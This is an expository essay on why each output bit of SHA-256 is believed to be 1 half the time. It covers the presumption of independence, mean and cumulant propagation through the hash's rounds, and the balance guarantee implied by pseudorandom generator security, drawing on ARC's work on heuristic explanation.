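# Explaining why a hash output bit is 1 half the time: cryptographic functions as test cases for heuristic explanation

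## What the claim says and what it means to explain it

A hash function is a public, deterministic function that maps an input to an output of fixed length, and its designers intend the output to look random. Programs use hash functions to check downloaded files for tampering, support digital signatures and produce random-looking numbers. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the full specification of SHA-256, one of the most common hash functions. SHA-256 takes a message of any length below 2^64 bits and returns 256 bits, and every step is simple arithmetic and logic on 32-bit words. Anyone can recompute its constants, which are the leading bits of the fractional parts of the square roots of the first eight primes and of the cube roots of the first sixty-four.

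The standard uses the three-letter message "abc" to show how padding works. The 24 bits of text come first, then a single 1, then 423 zeros, then the number 24 written out in 64 bits, which makes 512 bits in all. NIST's *NSRL Test Data*, a page of reference values for people who want to check their own software, gives the resulting output, or digest, in hexadecimal:

ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad

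Each character stands for four bits. The first one, b, is 1011, so the leftmost bit of the digest is 1. Anyone who hashes "abc" always gets that same 1. Of the page's two other messages, a string of 56 letters gives a leftmost bit of 0, and a million repetitions of "a" gives a 1.

People who work with SHA-256 are very confident that the leftmost bit of a digest is 1 half the time. An output bit is called balanced if it equals 1 on exactly or nearly half of all inputs. Their confidence is a little strange, because the function contains no randomness and nobody has proved that the bit is balanced. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the safety of AI systems, lists the behavior of certain hash functions among the facts that seem to arise from a lack of structure and that mathematicians have little hope of proving. The list also includes the normality of π, which implies that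 each decimal digit appears a tenth of the time.

In the standard, NIST calls its hash algorithms secure because it is infeasible to find a message that produces a given digest, or to find two messages with the same digest. Neither property implies that an output bit is 1 half the time. If one appended a constant 1 to every SHA-256 digest, the new 257-bit function would be just as hard to invert or find collisions for, but its last bit would always be 1.

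People also say that each output bit of a pseudorandom generator is 1 half the time. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic function that stretches a short random input, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. An algorithm that tries to tell them apart is called a distinguisher. A generator that turns 128 bits into 256 has 2^128 seeds, so it has at most 2^128 possible outputs. There are 2^256 strings of that length, so at most a 2^-128 fraction of them can ever appear. The output is therefore very far from truly random, and the claim that it can't be told from coin flips can hold only for efficient tests.

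ARC's interest in such cases comes from neural networks, for which it thinks proofs are too strict a standard. It proposes using heuristic explanations instead, which are arguments that derive an estimate from a function's structure, on the presumption that there is no further structure until someone points some out. A hash function is a clean test case because almost everyone accepts the estimate without being able to justify it in full. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses SHA-256 as one example of this kind of reasoning and is the source of much of the vocabulary below.

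### Three readings of "half the time"

On the plainest reading, the claim is about the share of inputs for which a particular output bit of a particular hash function is 1. We will call this the input share. The inputs must be limited for the count to be finite, and the natural choice is the 2^256 inputs of exactly 256 bits. The input share is then a definite number that does not depend on what anybody knows, like the share of numbers below 1,000 that are prime.

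A second reading fixes the input and varies the function. Barak, in *Lecture 7* of a course on cryptography, explains that theorists discuss hash functions as keyed collections, with one function for each key, whereas in practice people think of a hash function as a single function without a key. He reconciles the two by treating the standardized constants in the practical function as one choice of key. On this reading, "half the time" means that the output bit for a given message is 1 under half of the possible keys. SHA-256 has only one set of constants, so averaging over keys requires imagining the functions that other constants would have produced.

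For a pseudorandom generator, the average is over seeds. A seed is the generator's input, so this average is also an input share. The setting differs, though, because someone draws the seed at random and keeps it hidden, and cryptographers state their definitions in terms of that draw.

On the remaining reading, the claim describes a person's credence. Someone about to hash a particular file with SHA-256 would accept even odds on either value of the leftmost output bit, so their credence that it is 1 is one half. Their credence moves to 0 or 1 as soon as they run the program, although nothing about SHA-256 has changed.

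These readings often agree, which is why one sentence serves for all of them, but they can differ. Suppose a toy collection has two keys, and the function with key 0 outputs 0 on every input while the function with key 1 outputs 1 on every input. The key average is exactly one half for every message, but the input share is 0 for one function and 1 for the other. Balance is also much weaker than unpredictability. The function that returns the first bit of its input has an input share of exactly one half, but nobody who can see the input has a credence of one half about the output.

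The input share is also easy to confuse with the fraction of ones in a single digest. The digest of "abc" contains 120 ones and 136 zeros, but those counts cover 256 bits on one input. The input share concerns one bit across 2^256 inputs.

Different arguments about hash bits concern different readings of the claim. The derivation that carries a probability of one half through the operations of SHA-256 estimates the input share. The security guarantee of a pseudorandom generator is about the average over seeds. A check on a single digest or a single run concerns the credence, because one bit on one input has no share to measure. Statistical tests that hash many messages give evidence about the input share, while those that draw many keys give evidence about the key average. Two standards for accepting an estimate without a proof are that no known argument changes it and that it leaves little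 surprise. Both apply to someone's best guess about the input share.

Christiano and colleagues connect the readings in a footnote. Their methods usually treat each input bit as an unknown with probability one half, and so guess the output on an unseen input instead of summing over all inputs. They regard the two perspectives as essentially equivalent because expectation is linear: the expected value of the output bit on a uniformly random input is the input share. So a credence of one half about an unseen random input is justified exactly when a best guess of one half for the input share is. This equivalence does not cover "abc", which nobody drew at random.

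### How close to half

We shouldn't expect the input share to be exactly one half. To see how far off it might be, we can imagine a function with no structure. The blog Decentralized Thoughts describes one as a "guy in the sky" who flips coins. When someone gives him a new input, he flips 256 coins, writes the input and the result on a scroll, and returns the result. If the input is old, he looks it up and returns the same answer. Cryptographers call this idealized object a random oracle.

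SHA-256 is not a random oracle, and no program could be. A random oracle's table of 2^256 independent results has no short description, whereas SHA-256 can be described in a few pages. Barak warns that treating a real hash function as random is not even a formal conjecture, because some protocols are safe with a truly random function but unsafe with every efficiently computable replacement. For balance, though, SHA-256 only has to resemble a random function in the number of inputs for which a given output bit is 1.

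For a truly random function, that number is the count of heads in 2^256 fair coin flips. Its mean is half the number of flips, 2^255. Its variance is a quarter of the number of flips, 2^254, so its standard deviation is 2^127. The count would therefore typically miss 2^255 by something like 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38 inputs. As a share of all 2^256 inputs, that is a deviation from one half of about 2^-129, or roughly 1.5 × 10^-39.

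For 16-bit inputs, the same calculation covers 65,536 inputs. The expected number that give a 1 is 32,768, with a standard deviation of 128, so the share of 1s typically differs from one half by 1/512, or 0.2 percentage points. Every two additional input bits halve that difference. Perfect balance would be surprising, because the chance that 2^256 fair coin flips come out exactly even is about 0.8 × 2^-128. If somebody proved that SHA-256 had a perfectly balanced output bit on 256-bit inputs, the natural conclusion would be that some hidden symmetry was responsible.

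The specification of SHA-256 completely determines the count, so the count is not random, but no one knows what it is or has any prospect of finding it. The figure of 2^-129 describes how the share varies across random functions. It applies to SHA-256 only if we reason about SHA-256 as though it were a typical random function, and we need to justify doing so.

### The presumption of independence

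The usual defense starts from the presumption of independence, a rule for estimating the product of two quantities when nobody knows how they are related. Given estimates of X and Y, the default estimate is E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. For two events, the probability of both is presumed to be the product of their separate probabilities. Christiano and colleagues credit the rule to the mathematician Terence Tao, who called it the "basic heuristic" in a 2012 blog post, and they consider it close to inevitable for anyone committed to making some guess. With no information about how the quantities are related, there is no more reason to guess a positive correlation than a negative one.

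The first illustration comes from number theory. A twin prime pair is a pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians have proved that a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is much harder to determine how often x and x + 2 are both prime. If we presume that the two events are independent, the probability is 1/(ln N)^2, which gives about N/(ln N)^2 pairs up to N. This predicts roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100.

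The same argument applied to x and x + 1 also predicts N/(ln N)^2 pairs, and infinitely many in total. This is wrong, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Arguments of this kind are defeasible, meaning that a new argument can overturn or revise their conclusions. The twin prime estimate also needs revision, though a mild one. If x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime, while accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and the larger primes lowers that chance. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent. Number theorists expect no further correction of that size, but they cannot rule one out without a proof.

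Christiano and colleagues separate two kinds of doubt about such an estimate. The first is chance. The interval from 10,000 to 10,100 might contain no twin primes, or three, and nobody would look for a reason. The second is defeasibility, the possibility that somebody has overlooked a relation. The calculated probabilities measure only chance. For SHA-256, the figure of 2^-129 is how far chance would typically move the share from one half if there were no relation to find. A true bias of 2^-60 would lie 2^69 standard deviations from the expected value, too far to attribute to chance, and the calculation above would not have revealed it.

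To make this style of argument precise, Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They model it on a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports that the statement is proved, disproved, or neither. A proof checker reports "neither" until it receives a valid proof, and one valid proof settles the question. A heuristic estimator must give a guess even when it has no arguments, and it must take a set of arguments because one argument may overturn another. If Alice gives a reason to think the number is high and Bob gives a reason to think it is low, the estimator has to take both into account. The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have, including the presumption of independence, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with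 all six.

An estimator can return one half without using any information about the hash function. One of their examples of a bad estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and guesses the midpoint between the best bounds so far. One can prove only that the share of inputs for which an output bit of SHA-256 is 1 lies between 0 and 1, so this estimator returns one half. That is the accepted answer, but it reflects no knowledge of SHA-256. The midpoint rule fails when the question is how often two unrelated bits A and B are both 1. The presumption of independence gives one quarter, but the midpoint rule gives one half again. It also gives one half for each of the other three combinations, so the four shares add up to 2 when they must total 1. An explanation of why a hash bit is 1 half the time has to derive the half from something about the function.

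### Deducing an estimate and sampling for one

A much more obvious way to support the claim is to hash a million random messages and count how often the leftmost bit is 1. This is called Monte Carlo estimation. If the bit is balanced, the observed share of 1s will usually fall within a tenth of a percentage point of one half. Christiano and colleagues grant that such evidence can be more convincing than a heuristic argument. A large enough random sample reflects every relation, including crucial ones that a person reasoning from structure may have missed.

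They still find sampling unsatisfying and explain why in an appendix. A sample can show that a circuit outputs 1 most of the time without showing why. The sampler learns nothing from the circuit's design, and would get the same estimate if someone scrambled the circuit beyond recognition without changing its behavior. To write a short proof that the circuit always outputs 1, someone would have to find the relevant structure, and the proof would also show which changes to the circuit leave the result intact.

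That last test gives a sensible verdict on SHA-256. Suppose someone replaces the constants from the cube roots with other constants. An argument that carries probabilities through the operations goes through exactly as before, because adding a known constant to a uniformly random word leaves it uniformly random. A million digests of the standard function contain no direct information about the altered one. The structural argument really does pick out features of the design on which the estimate depends and others on which it does not. (It would also go through unchanged for badly chosen constants that spoiled the balance, if there are any. That is defeasibility again.)

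The paper's distinction between deductive and inductive estimates borrows from causal models, in which earlier variables determine later ones. The definition of a circuit comes first, then the structural facts that follow from it, and last the individual outputs. A deductive estimate follows this order, reasoning from the definition to the structural facts and then to the estimate. Sampling gives an inductive estimate because it reasons backward, starting from outputs and inferring that something earlier must be making them come out that way.

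Deductive and inductive reasoning treat the same observation very differently. Before any hashing, the best guess for the number of 256-bit inputs whose hash has leftmost bit 1 is 2^255, with each input contributing one half. If somebody hashes one input and gets a 1, that input's contribution rises from one half to 1, so the deductive estimate of the total rises by one half, however the input was picked. If they hash a million inputs and get a 1 every time, the deductive estimate rises by 500,000, which changes the estimated share of inputs by about 4 × 10^-72. An inductive reasoner who knows that the inputs were a fair sample will conclude that the bit is almost always 1. That conclusion is surely right, and anyone interested in SHA-256 would drop the structural estimate and look for the mistake in it, but the million digests don't show what the mistake is.

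Sampling also cannot detect very small biases. Detecting a bias of a given size takes roughly one over four times its square in samples. With 2^60 hashes, a very large computation, one could notice a bias of about 2^-31. A bias of 2^-129, the figure for a random function, would take about 2^256 samples, as many as there are inputs. For biases between these two sizes, counting doesn't help, and any support for the belief that SHA-256 is balanced must come from reasoning about its structure. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that telling a probability of 2^-256 from one of 2^-512 would take about 2^256 samples, while a heuristic argument can often distinguish them with exponentially less work.

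Sampling doesn't explain a circuit's behavior because it infers an unnamed cause from the outputs, and this is still true when the inputs are chosen deterministically. The paper shows this by replacing the random inputs with pseudorandom ones, so that the estimate is the average output of the circuit on the values f(0), f(1) and so on up to f(k), for some complicated, random-looking function f. Anyone who repeats this procedure gets the same figure, and cryptographers strongly believe that for suitable functions f the figure still converges to the right answer for every circuit. But like the random version, it doesn't explain why the circuit behaves as it does. The use of randomness therefore can't be what distinguishes Monte Carlo estimates from proofs, which are deterministic. Someone who samples SHA-256 this way also relies on one deterministic function to pass for random in order to check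 whether another one does.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they do not formalize the distinction between deduction and sampling. Their formal definition of a heuristic estimator does not enforce it either, since a program that averages over sampled inputs satisfies the definition. They use the distinction as an informal guide to which examples and algorithms are worth pursuing. Their view that a heuristic argument can show why something is true is also an intuition. They think that if there are infinitely many twin primes, this is probably "because" of the argument from independence, and that we should not necessarily expect to learn some deeper fact about the primes. By the same reasoning, the leftmost bit of SHA-256's output would be balanced because each operation turns evenly distributed values into evenly distributed values, and there may be nothing more to know. A skeptic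 could object that failing to notice any structure is not an explanation, and there is not yet a formal definition with which to answer that objection.

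## How the one-half estimate is derived for SHA-256

To derive the estimate, one writes SHA-256 as a boolean circuit, a fixed sequence of gates that each combine one or two earlier bits into a new bit. The circuit's inputs are the message bits, and each is 1 with probability one half. An exact calculation of how often the output bit is 1 would have to account for every relation among many thousands of intermediate bits. Christiano and colleagues describe a much simpler procedure, which they call mean propagation. It goes through the gates in order and works out each gate's probability of being 1 as if its inputs were independent. If the inputs are 1 with probabilities p and q, the rules are:

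| Gate | Output is 1 when | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 − p |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | pq |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | p + q − pq |
| XOR | the inputs differ | p + q − 2pq |

The NOT rule is always exact, and the others are exact when the two inputs are independent. If both inputs are unbiased, meaning each is 1 with probability 1/2, the rules give 1/4 for AND, 3/4 for OR and 1/2 for XOR. Most of the derivation relies on the fact that the XOR of two independent bits is unbiased if either bit is. If p is 1/2, the XOR formula becomes 1/2 + q − q, which is 1/2 whatever q is.

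### One round of SHA-256

SHA-256 keeps a state of eight 32-bit words, which NIST labels a to h. They start at the eight constants taken from square roots. Padding extends a 256-bit message to a single 512-bit block, which the function splits into sixteen words, W0 to W15. It then expands these into sixty-four words and runs sixty-four rounds, using one word per round, from W0 in round 1 to W63 in round 64.

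Each round uses a handful of operations. A rotation moves the bits of a word around in a circle. The function Σ0 makes three copies of a word, rotated by 2, 13 and 22 places, and XORs them together, and Σ1 does the same with rotations of 6, 11 and 25. Ch, short for "choose", looks at each position of e and takes the bit from f if e has a 1 there and from g if e has a 0. Maj returns the majority value of a, b and c at each position. Addition is ordinary addition modulo 2^32, so any carry out of the top place disappears. With K standing for the round's constant and W for its message word, a round computes two temporary words:

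T1 = h + Σ1(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K + W

T2 = Σ0(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

The new a is T1 + T2, and the new e is d + T1. The other six words move along one place: the old a becomes b, the old b becomes c, and so on. After round 64, the function adds the starting constants to the eight words and joins the results to form the digest. The digest's leftmost bit is therefore the top bit of the sum of the final a and a known constant.

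Suppose all the words entering a round consist of independent, unbiased bits. Rotation only moves bits, so they stay unbiased. Each bit of Σ0 or Σ1 is the XOR of three different input bits, so it is unbiased too. Ch returns a bit of f or a bit of g, both unbiased, so its output is unbiased even if e is not. For Maj, flipping all three inputs flips the output, so exactly four of the eight input combinations give a 1.

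Addition takes slightly more care because the carries are biased. The carry out of the lowest place is 1 only when both lowest bits are 1, which has probability 1/4. The next carry is 1 with probability 3/8, the one after it with probability 7/16, and so on toward one half. The sum still takes each of its 2^32 values equally often, because if we fix one word and let the other run through all its values, the sum also takes every value exactly once. Only one of the words has to be uniform, as long as it is independent of the other.

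The new a and the new e are therefore uniform. Repeating the argument sixty-four times shows that the final a is uniform. Adding a constant leaves it uniform, so its top bit is 1 with probability one half. Christiano and colleagues sketch this derivation in a few lines.

The independence assumption within a round is stronger than necessary. Σ1(e) and Ch(e, f, g) are not independent because both depend on e, and Σ0(a) and Maj(a, b, c) both depend on a. The derivation still works because h appears in the round only once. If h is uniform and independent of the other terms in the sum, T1 is uniform whatever those terms are. This would be true even if Ch and Maj always returned zero. They help make SHA-256 hard to invert, but the estimate that its output is balanced does not depend on them.

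### Where the presumption starts

For messages of exactly 256 bits, part of this derivation is a proof. The message fills W0 to W7, and the padding fills W8 to W15. The padding is the same for every message and consists of zeros apart from two 1s.

In round 1 the state is all constants, so the only randomness comes from W0. Adding W0 makes the new a and the new e each uniform. They are not independent, because the new a minus the new e equals T2 − d, which is the same for every message in round 1. In round 2 mean propagation wrongly treats them as independent. It still gets the right probabilities, because round 2 adds W1, which is independent of both.

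After round 8 the state words are independent, because the message can be recovered from the state. The difference between the a and the e computed in the same round reveals the a computed four rounds earlier, and repeating this step recovers all the earlier states and then W0 to W7. Two different messages therefore never lead to the same state. Since there are 2^256 messages and 2^256 possible states, each state occurs exactly once. Rounds 9 to 16 add only padding words and are also reversible, so they keep different states different, and the state after sixteen rounds is exactly uniform.

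If SHA-256 stopped after its first sixteen rounds, each output bit would be 1 for exactly half of all 256-bit messages, or 2^255 of them, because those rounds are reversible.

Round 17 is the first to need the presumption. It uses W16, which the stretching rule computes from earlier words. Because several of those are zero padding, W16 is W0 + σ0(W1), where σ0 is another XOR of three copies of a word, two rotated by 7 and 18 places and one shifted by 3. W16 is uniform, and the same kind of backward calculation shows that the eight words W16 to W23 together take every possible combination of values exactly once. So the state after round 16 and the next eight words added to it are each uniform. Mean propagation treats the two as unrelated, even though both are scrambled versions of the same 256 message bits and either one completely determines the other.

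For the remaining forty-eight rounds, the estimate depends on assuming that this relation is too complicated to bias the sums. That seems very plausible, but it hasn't been proved, and attacks on versions of SHA-2 with fewer rounds exploit structure that extends across rounds.

### The answer depends on the size of the pieces

The derivation above estimated Ch and Maj by considering all eight combinations of their three input bits. A more literal use of mean propagation would go through them gate by gate. NIST defines Ch as (e ∧ f) ⊕ (¬e ∧ g), where ∧ is AND, ⊕ is XOR and ¬ is NOT. Each AND has an estimated mean of 1/4, and the XOR rule then gives 1/4 + 1/4 − 2/16 = 3/8. The true mean is 1/2. The XOR rule gives too low a figure because it assumes a 1/16 chance that both ANDs output 1, and subtracts it twice. In fact they can never both output 1, because one requires e to be 1 and the other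 requires it to be 0.

The estimate for Maj, defined as (a ∧ b) ⊕ (a ∧ c) ⊕ (b ∧ c), is wrong in the same way. It is 3/8 after the first XOR and 7/16 after the second, again below 1/2.

The estimate also changes if we write the same function differently. NIST points out that replacing XOR with OR in these two definitions produces identical results. Programmers often use shorter forms: g ⊕ (e ∧ (f ⊕ g)) for Ch, and (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a ∨ b)) for Maj, where ∨ is OR. They appear in the lecture code in University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Secure Hash Algorithm SHA-256* and in the code that Jean-Luc Cooke wrote for the Linux kernel. All of these versions agree on every input, but mean propagation gives them different probabilities:

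| How the function is written | Ch | Maj |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's definitions | 3/8 | 7/16 |
| The same, with OR in place of XOR | 7/16 | 37/64 |
| Shorter forms used in software | 1/2 | 17/32 |
| Taken whole | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Mean propagation can therefore give different estimates for the same function, depending on how it is written. Using larger pieces is safer because the calculation within each piece is exact. However, the work doubles with each additional input bit. Ch has only eight input combinations to check, but treating all of SHA-256 as one piece would require hashing 2^256 messages.

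The choice of row in the table does not affect the final estimate for SHA-256. The round adds the output of Ch to h, and at each position addition XORs in a bit of h, so an estimate of 3/8 for Ch becomes 3/8 + 1/2 − 2 × 3/16 = 1/2. The output of Maj is also added to other words before it reaches the state. These additions remove any error from the earlier estimates, so the estimate for every bit of the state is one half.

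The same step would also hide a real bias, because it treats its inputs as independent. For example, the XOR of an unbiased bit with an exact copy of itself is always 0, but the rule for independent inputs gives 1/2. The step therefore removes bias only if the added word is independent of what it is added to. In SHA-256, h is the value of e computed four rounds earlier, and it has influenced every round since. We can prove that this causes no bias through round 16 on 256-bit messages. After that, mean propagation would give one half whether or not there was a bias.

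### A circuit where the error reaches the output

Christiano and colleagues give a small circuit in which no later step hides the mistake. It has three input bits, z1, z2 and z3, and one way to write it is

[(z1 ∨ z2) ∧ (z1 ⊕ z3)] ⊕ [(z2 ∨ z3) ∧ (z1 ⊕ z3)]

Mean propagation estimates a probability of 3/4 for each OR and 1/2 for z1 ⊕ z3, so its estimate for each of the two AND gates is 3/8. Its estimate for the last XOR is then (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47 percent. But the circuit returns 1 on only two of its eight inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true probability is 25 percent.

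The estimate of 3/8 is correct for both AND gates, so the whole error comes from the last step. Because the gates share the input z1 ⊕ z3, they tend to be 1 together. Both are 1 on two of the eight inputs, or 16/64 of the time, whereas independent gates would both be 1 only 9/64 of the time. The difference, 7/64, is the covariance of their outputs X and Y, defined as E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. Subtracting twice the covariance from the XOR rule's estimate of 30/64 gives the correct value, 30/64 − 14/64 = 16/64.

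### Tracking correlations

An estimator that wants to make this correction has to calculate covariances as it goes. The difficulty comes when it multiplies two quantities, as an AND gate does. To find how the product XY is related to some third quantity Z, Christiano and colleagues use the estimate

Cov(XY, Z) ≈ E[X]Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]Cov(X, Z)

This would be exact if X, Y and Z had a joint normal distribution. In general, it leaves out any relation among all three that does not show up in the pairs. They see this method, which uses the pairwise relations and presumes there are no others, as the natural next step after the presumption of independence.

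The rule has mixed results on SHA-256's own functions. For Ch, it gives the correct covariance of −1/16 between the two AND gates, and the estimate rises from 3/8 to the correct 1/2. For Maj, as NIST writes it, the estimate falls from 7/16 to 1/4, so taking more information into account makes it considerably worse. On the three-input circuit, the rule overstates the covariance and the estimate drops from 30/64 to 10/64, which is closer to the true value but now too low.

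What the rule misses in Maj is a relation among its three AND gates: if any two of them are 1, the third must be as well. Joint cumulants measure relations like this. The cumulant of a group of quantities is the part of their expected product that no smaller groups within it account for. For one quantity it is the mean, for two it is the covariance, and for three it is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − E[X]Cov(Y, Z) − E[Y]Cov(X, Z) − E[Z]Cov(X, Y)

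For the three AND gates in Maj this equals 1/16, and including it brings the estimate back to 1/2. The general method, cumulant propagation, carries such quantities through the circuit and treats every cumulant it doesn't track as zero.

Tracking every cumulant soon takes too much computation, since a circuit with n gates has about n²/2 pairs of gates and n³/6 triples. A heuristic argument here is a list of the cumulants that somebody thinks are worth tracking, and the estimator combines two people's arguments by merging their lists. Christiano and colleagues report that on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, tracking covariances often gave much more reasonable estimates than tracking means alone, and that higher cumulants continued to help. They do not present the experiments, and they acknowledge that it is easy to construct circuits where tracking covariances makes the estimate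 worse than ignoring them.

A more basic problem is that the method can return impossible values. The simplest example has three quantities X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance is 0.9 for X and Y and for Y and Z. The estimator isn't given the covariance of X and Z, so it assumes zero. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative.

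The same numbers can describe three unbiased bits, if we write their values as +1 and −1. X agrees with Y 95 percent of the time, and Y agrees with Z 95 percent of the time. X and Z can then differ at most 10 percent of the time, but an estimator that assumes they are independent estimates that they differ half the time. If it then calculates how often Y differs from both, it gets (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.5)/2, or minus 20 percent. This happens because the estimator uses some relations while ignoring others that they imply. Mean propagation never gives a negative probability, because its rules always turn probabilities into probabilities.

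This example has a good repair. If X and Z are related only through Y, their covariance should be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate from −1.2 to 0.42. But Christiano and colleagues know of no comparable repair for higher cumulants that avoids an exponential increase in work. They also reject replacing every negative estimate with zero, because that would discard the information that went into the estimate, and a simple version would break the requirement that the estimate for a sum equal the sum of the estimates.

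ARC has since had more success with multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks that alternate linear and nonlinear layers. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how to estimate the average output of a network with randomly chosen weights without running it. For wide networks, these estimates are more accurate than those from sampling. The method in the accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), carries cumulants from layer to layer. But the paper's main theorem bounds the error only on average over random weights, as the network's width grows without limit. SHA-256 is a single circuit of fixed size with fixed constants, so the theorem does not apply to it.

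### From one bit to a digest of all zeros

We can also use the presumption of independence to answer questions much harder than balance. Christiano and colleagues ask whether SHA-256 maps any 256-bit string to 256 zeros, and the probability they arrive at is a credence.

The estimate starts with the result that each output bit is 0 with probability one half. If the 256 bits of a digest are also independent, a given input produces all zeros with probability 2^-256. If the digests of different inputs are independent too, the probability that none of the 2^256 inputs produces all zeros is (1 − 2^-256) raised to the power 2^256. For any large N, (1 − 1/N)^N is very close to 1/e, or about 0.37. The probability that at least one input produces all zeros is therefore about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent.

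The presumption that a digest's bits are independent is separate from the claim that each bit is balanced. For example, a function that computed one balanced bit and repeated it 256 times would have balanced output bits, but half of all inputs would give all zeros.

The calculation above also presumes that different inputs behave independently, which is false for the sixteen-round version of SHA-256. In that version, every possible digest comes from exactly one 256-bit message, so the chance that some message gives all zeros is 100 percent. The calculation would still give 63 percent, even though its first two steps are exactly right in this case. Those steps imply that the expected number of successful inputs is one, however the inputs are related. Also presuming independence gives about a 37 percent chance of no successful input, 37 percent of exactly one, and 26 percent of two or more.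 In full SHA-256, each round from the seventeenth on adds a word that depends on the message, so we can no longer show that different messages lead to different digests, and almost everyone would expect some of them to collide.

Cryptographers have proved a limited form of independence between inputs for some block ciphers, which are keyed, reversible functions on blocks of fixed length. *Layout Graphs, Random Walks and the t-wise Independence of SPN Block Ciphers* considers a cipher with the dimensions of AES, the most widely used block cipher, but with random lookup tables in place of the standard ones. It shows that after seven rounds this cipher is within 2^-128 of pairwise independence, meaning that its outputs on any two inputs behave almost exactly like two unrelated random outputs. A proof like this needs something random to average over, such as a key, and SHA-256 has no key. Even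 exact pairwise independence would be too weak for the all-zeros estimate, because it would only guarantee that the chance of an all-zeros digest is at least one half. Getting to 63 percent would require independence among much larger groups of inputs.

Christiano and colleagues think it is easy to find arguments that shift the estimate by around 2^-256, but that one shifting it by 2^-128 would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

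### Which steps are valid and which are presumed

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes deduction–projection estimators, which alternate between two kinds of step. Deduction steps carry out one part of a calculation exactly, and projection steps simplify the result so that the calculation doesn't grow too large. In mean propagation, the deduction step works out the probabilities for the next operation. The projection step keeps those probabilities and discards every relation between the bits, so all the presumptions are made there.

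| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The rules for AND, OR and XOR, given independent inputs | Valid |
| Ch and Maj return 1 on four of their eight input combinations | Valid |
| A uniform word plus any word independent of it is uniform | Valid |
| For 256-bit messages, the state is exactly uniform after round 16 | Valid |
| In rounds 17 to 64, relations among the words being added do not bias the sums | Presumed |
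| Adding the starting constants leaves a uniform word uniform | Valid |
| The 256 bits of one digest are independent (all-zeros estimate only) | Presumed |
| The digests of different inputs are independent (all-zeros estimate only) | Presumed |
| With those probabilities, the chance of an all-zeros digest is about 1 − 1/e | Valid |

The claim about the leftmost bit needs only one of the three presumptions, and in a weaker form than the table suggests. Bias in an earlier round would not matter if a later addition removed it, just as the fixed difference between a and e after round 1 is harmless. The top bit of the first output word only has to be 1 for close to half of the messages. Mean propagation presumes far more than that about every round from the seventeenth on, so the presumption could fail in many places and the estimate could still be right.

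## What a secure pseudorandom generator guarantees about its output bits

From round 17 on, the estimate for SHA-256 depends on a presumption that nobody has proved. For pseudorandom generators, cryptographers instead define security and then prove, in a few lines, that each output bit of a secure generator is 1 for almost exactly half of all seeds. This proof doesn't rely on a presumption of independence, but it does rely on the generator being secure, which nobody has proved for any generator.

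### Distinguishers and advantage

Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, describe a generator's security with two numbers, t and ε. The generator G turns a seed of n bits into a string of m bits, where m is larger than n. A distinguisher D is a circuit of size at most t that takes a string of m bits and either accepts or rejects it. Its advantage is

|Pr[D accepts G(s)] − Pr[D accepts r]|

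where s is a uniformly random seed and r is a uniformly random string of m bits. If no distinguisher of size t or less has an advantage above ε, then G is a (t, ε)-pseudorandom generator.

For example, a generator could take two seed bits, s1 and s2, and output s1, s2 and s1 AND s2. The third output bit is 1 for one seed in four. A distinguisher that accepts whenever the third bit is 1 accepts a quarter of the generated strings and half of the random ones, so its advantage is 1/4. Replacing the AND with an XOR makes each output bit 1 for exactly half the seeds, but the generator is still insecure. The XOR of its three output bits is always 0, so a distinguisher that accepts whenever this XOR is 0 accepts every generated string and half of the random ones, which gives it an advantage of 1/2.

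Bogdanov and Rosen note that t and ε have no obvious typical values. Theorists usually let the seed length n grow. The weakest notion of security in common use requires ε to shrink faster than one over any polynomial in n, for distinguishers of polynomial size. In the strongest, t grows exponentially and ε shrinks exponentially. For example, if a generator with 128-bit seeds and 256-bit outputs is secure with t = 2^60 and ε = 2^-30, no circuit of up to 2^60 gates has an advantage of more than about one in a billion.

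### Every output bit is nearly balanced

Let p be the share of seeds for which a given output bit is 1. A distinguisher that reads only this bit and accepts if it is 1 accepts generated strings with probability p and random strings with probability 1/2, so its advantage is |p − 1/2|. Reading one bit takes a circuit far smaller than t, so if the generator is secure, |p − 1/2| is at most ε.

In the example, this proof places p within about one billionth of one half. For a function with no structure and 2^128 seeds, p would typically miss one half by only about 2^-65, so the security assumption allows a bias 2^35 times as large. Assuming a smaller ε for very small circuits would tighten the bound, but that would be a further assumption.

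The argument works for any efficient function C of the output. If C returns 0 or 1, then C is itself a distinguisher, and its average on generated strings must lie within ε of its average on random ones. If C returns values between 0 and 1, a distinguisher can draw a random threshold and accept when the value of C exceeds it. It then accepts with a probability equal to the average of C, so the same bound holds, provided that C and the comparison fit within t gates. (Distinguishers don't really need the random draw, because a circuit can have the most favorable threshold built in.)

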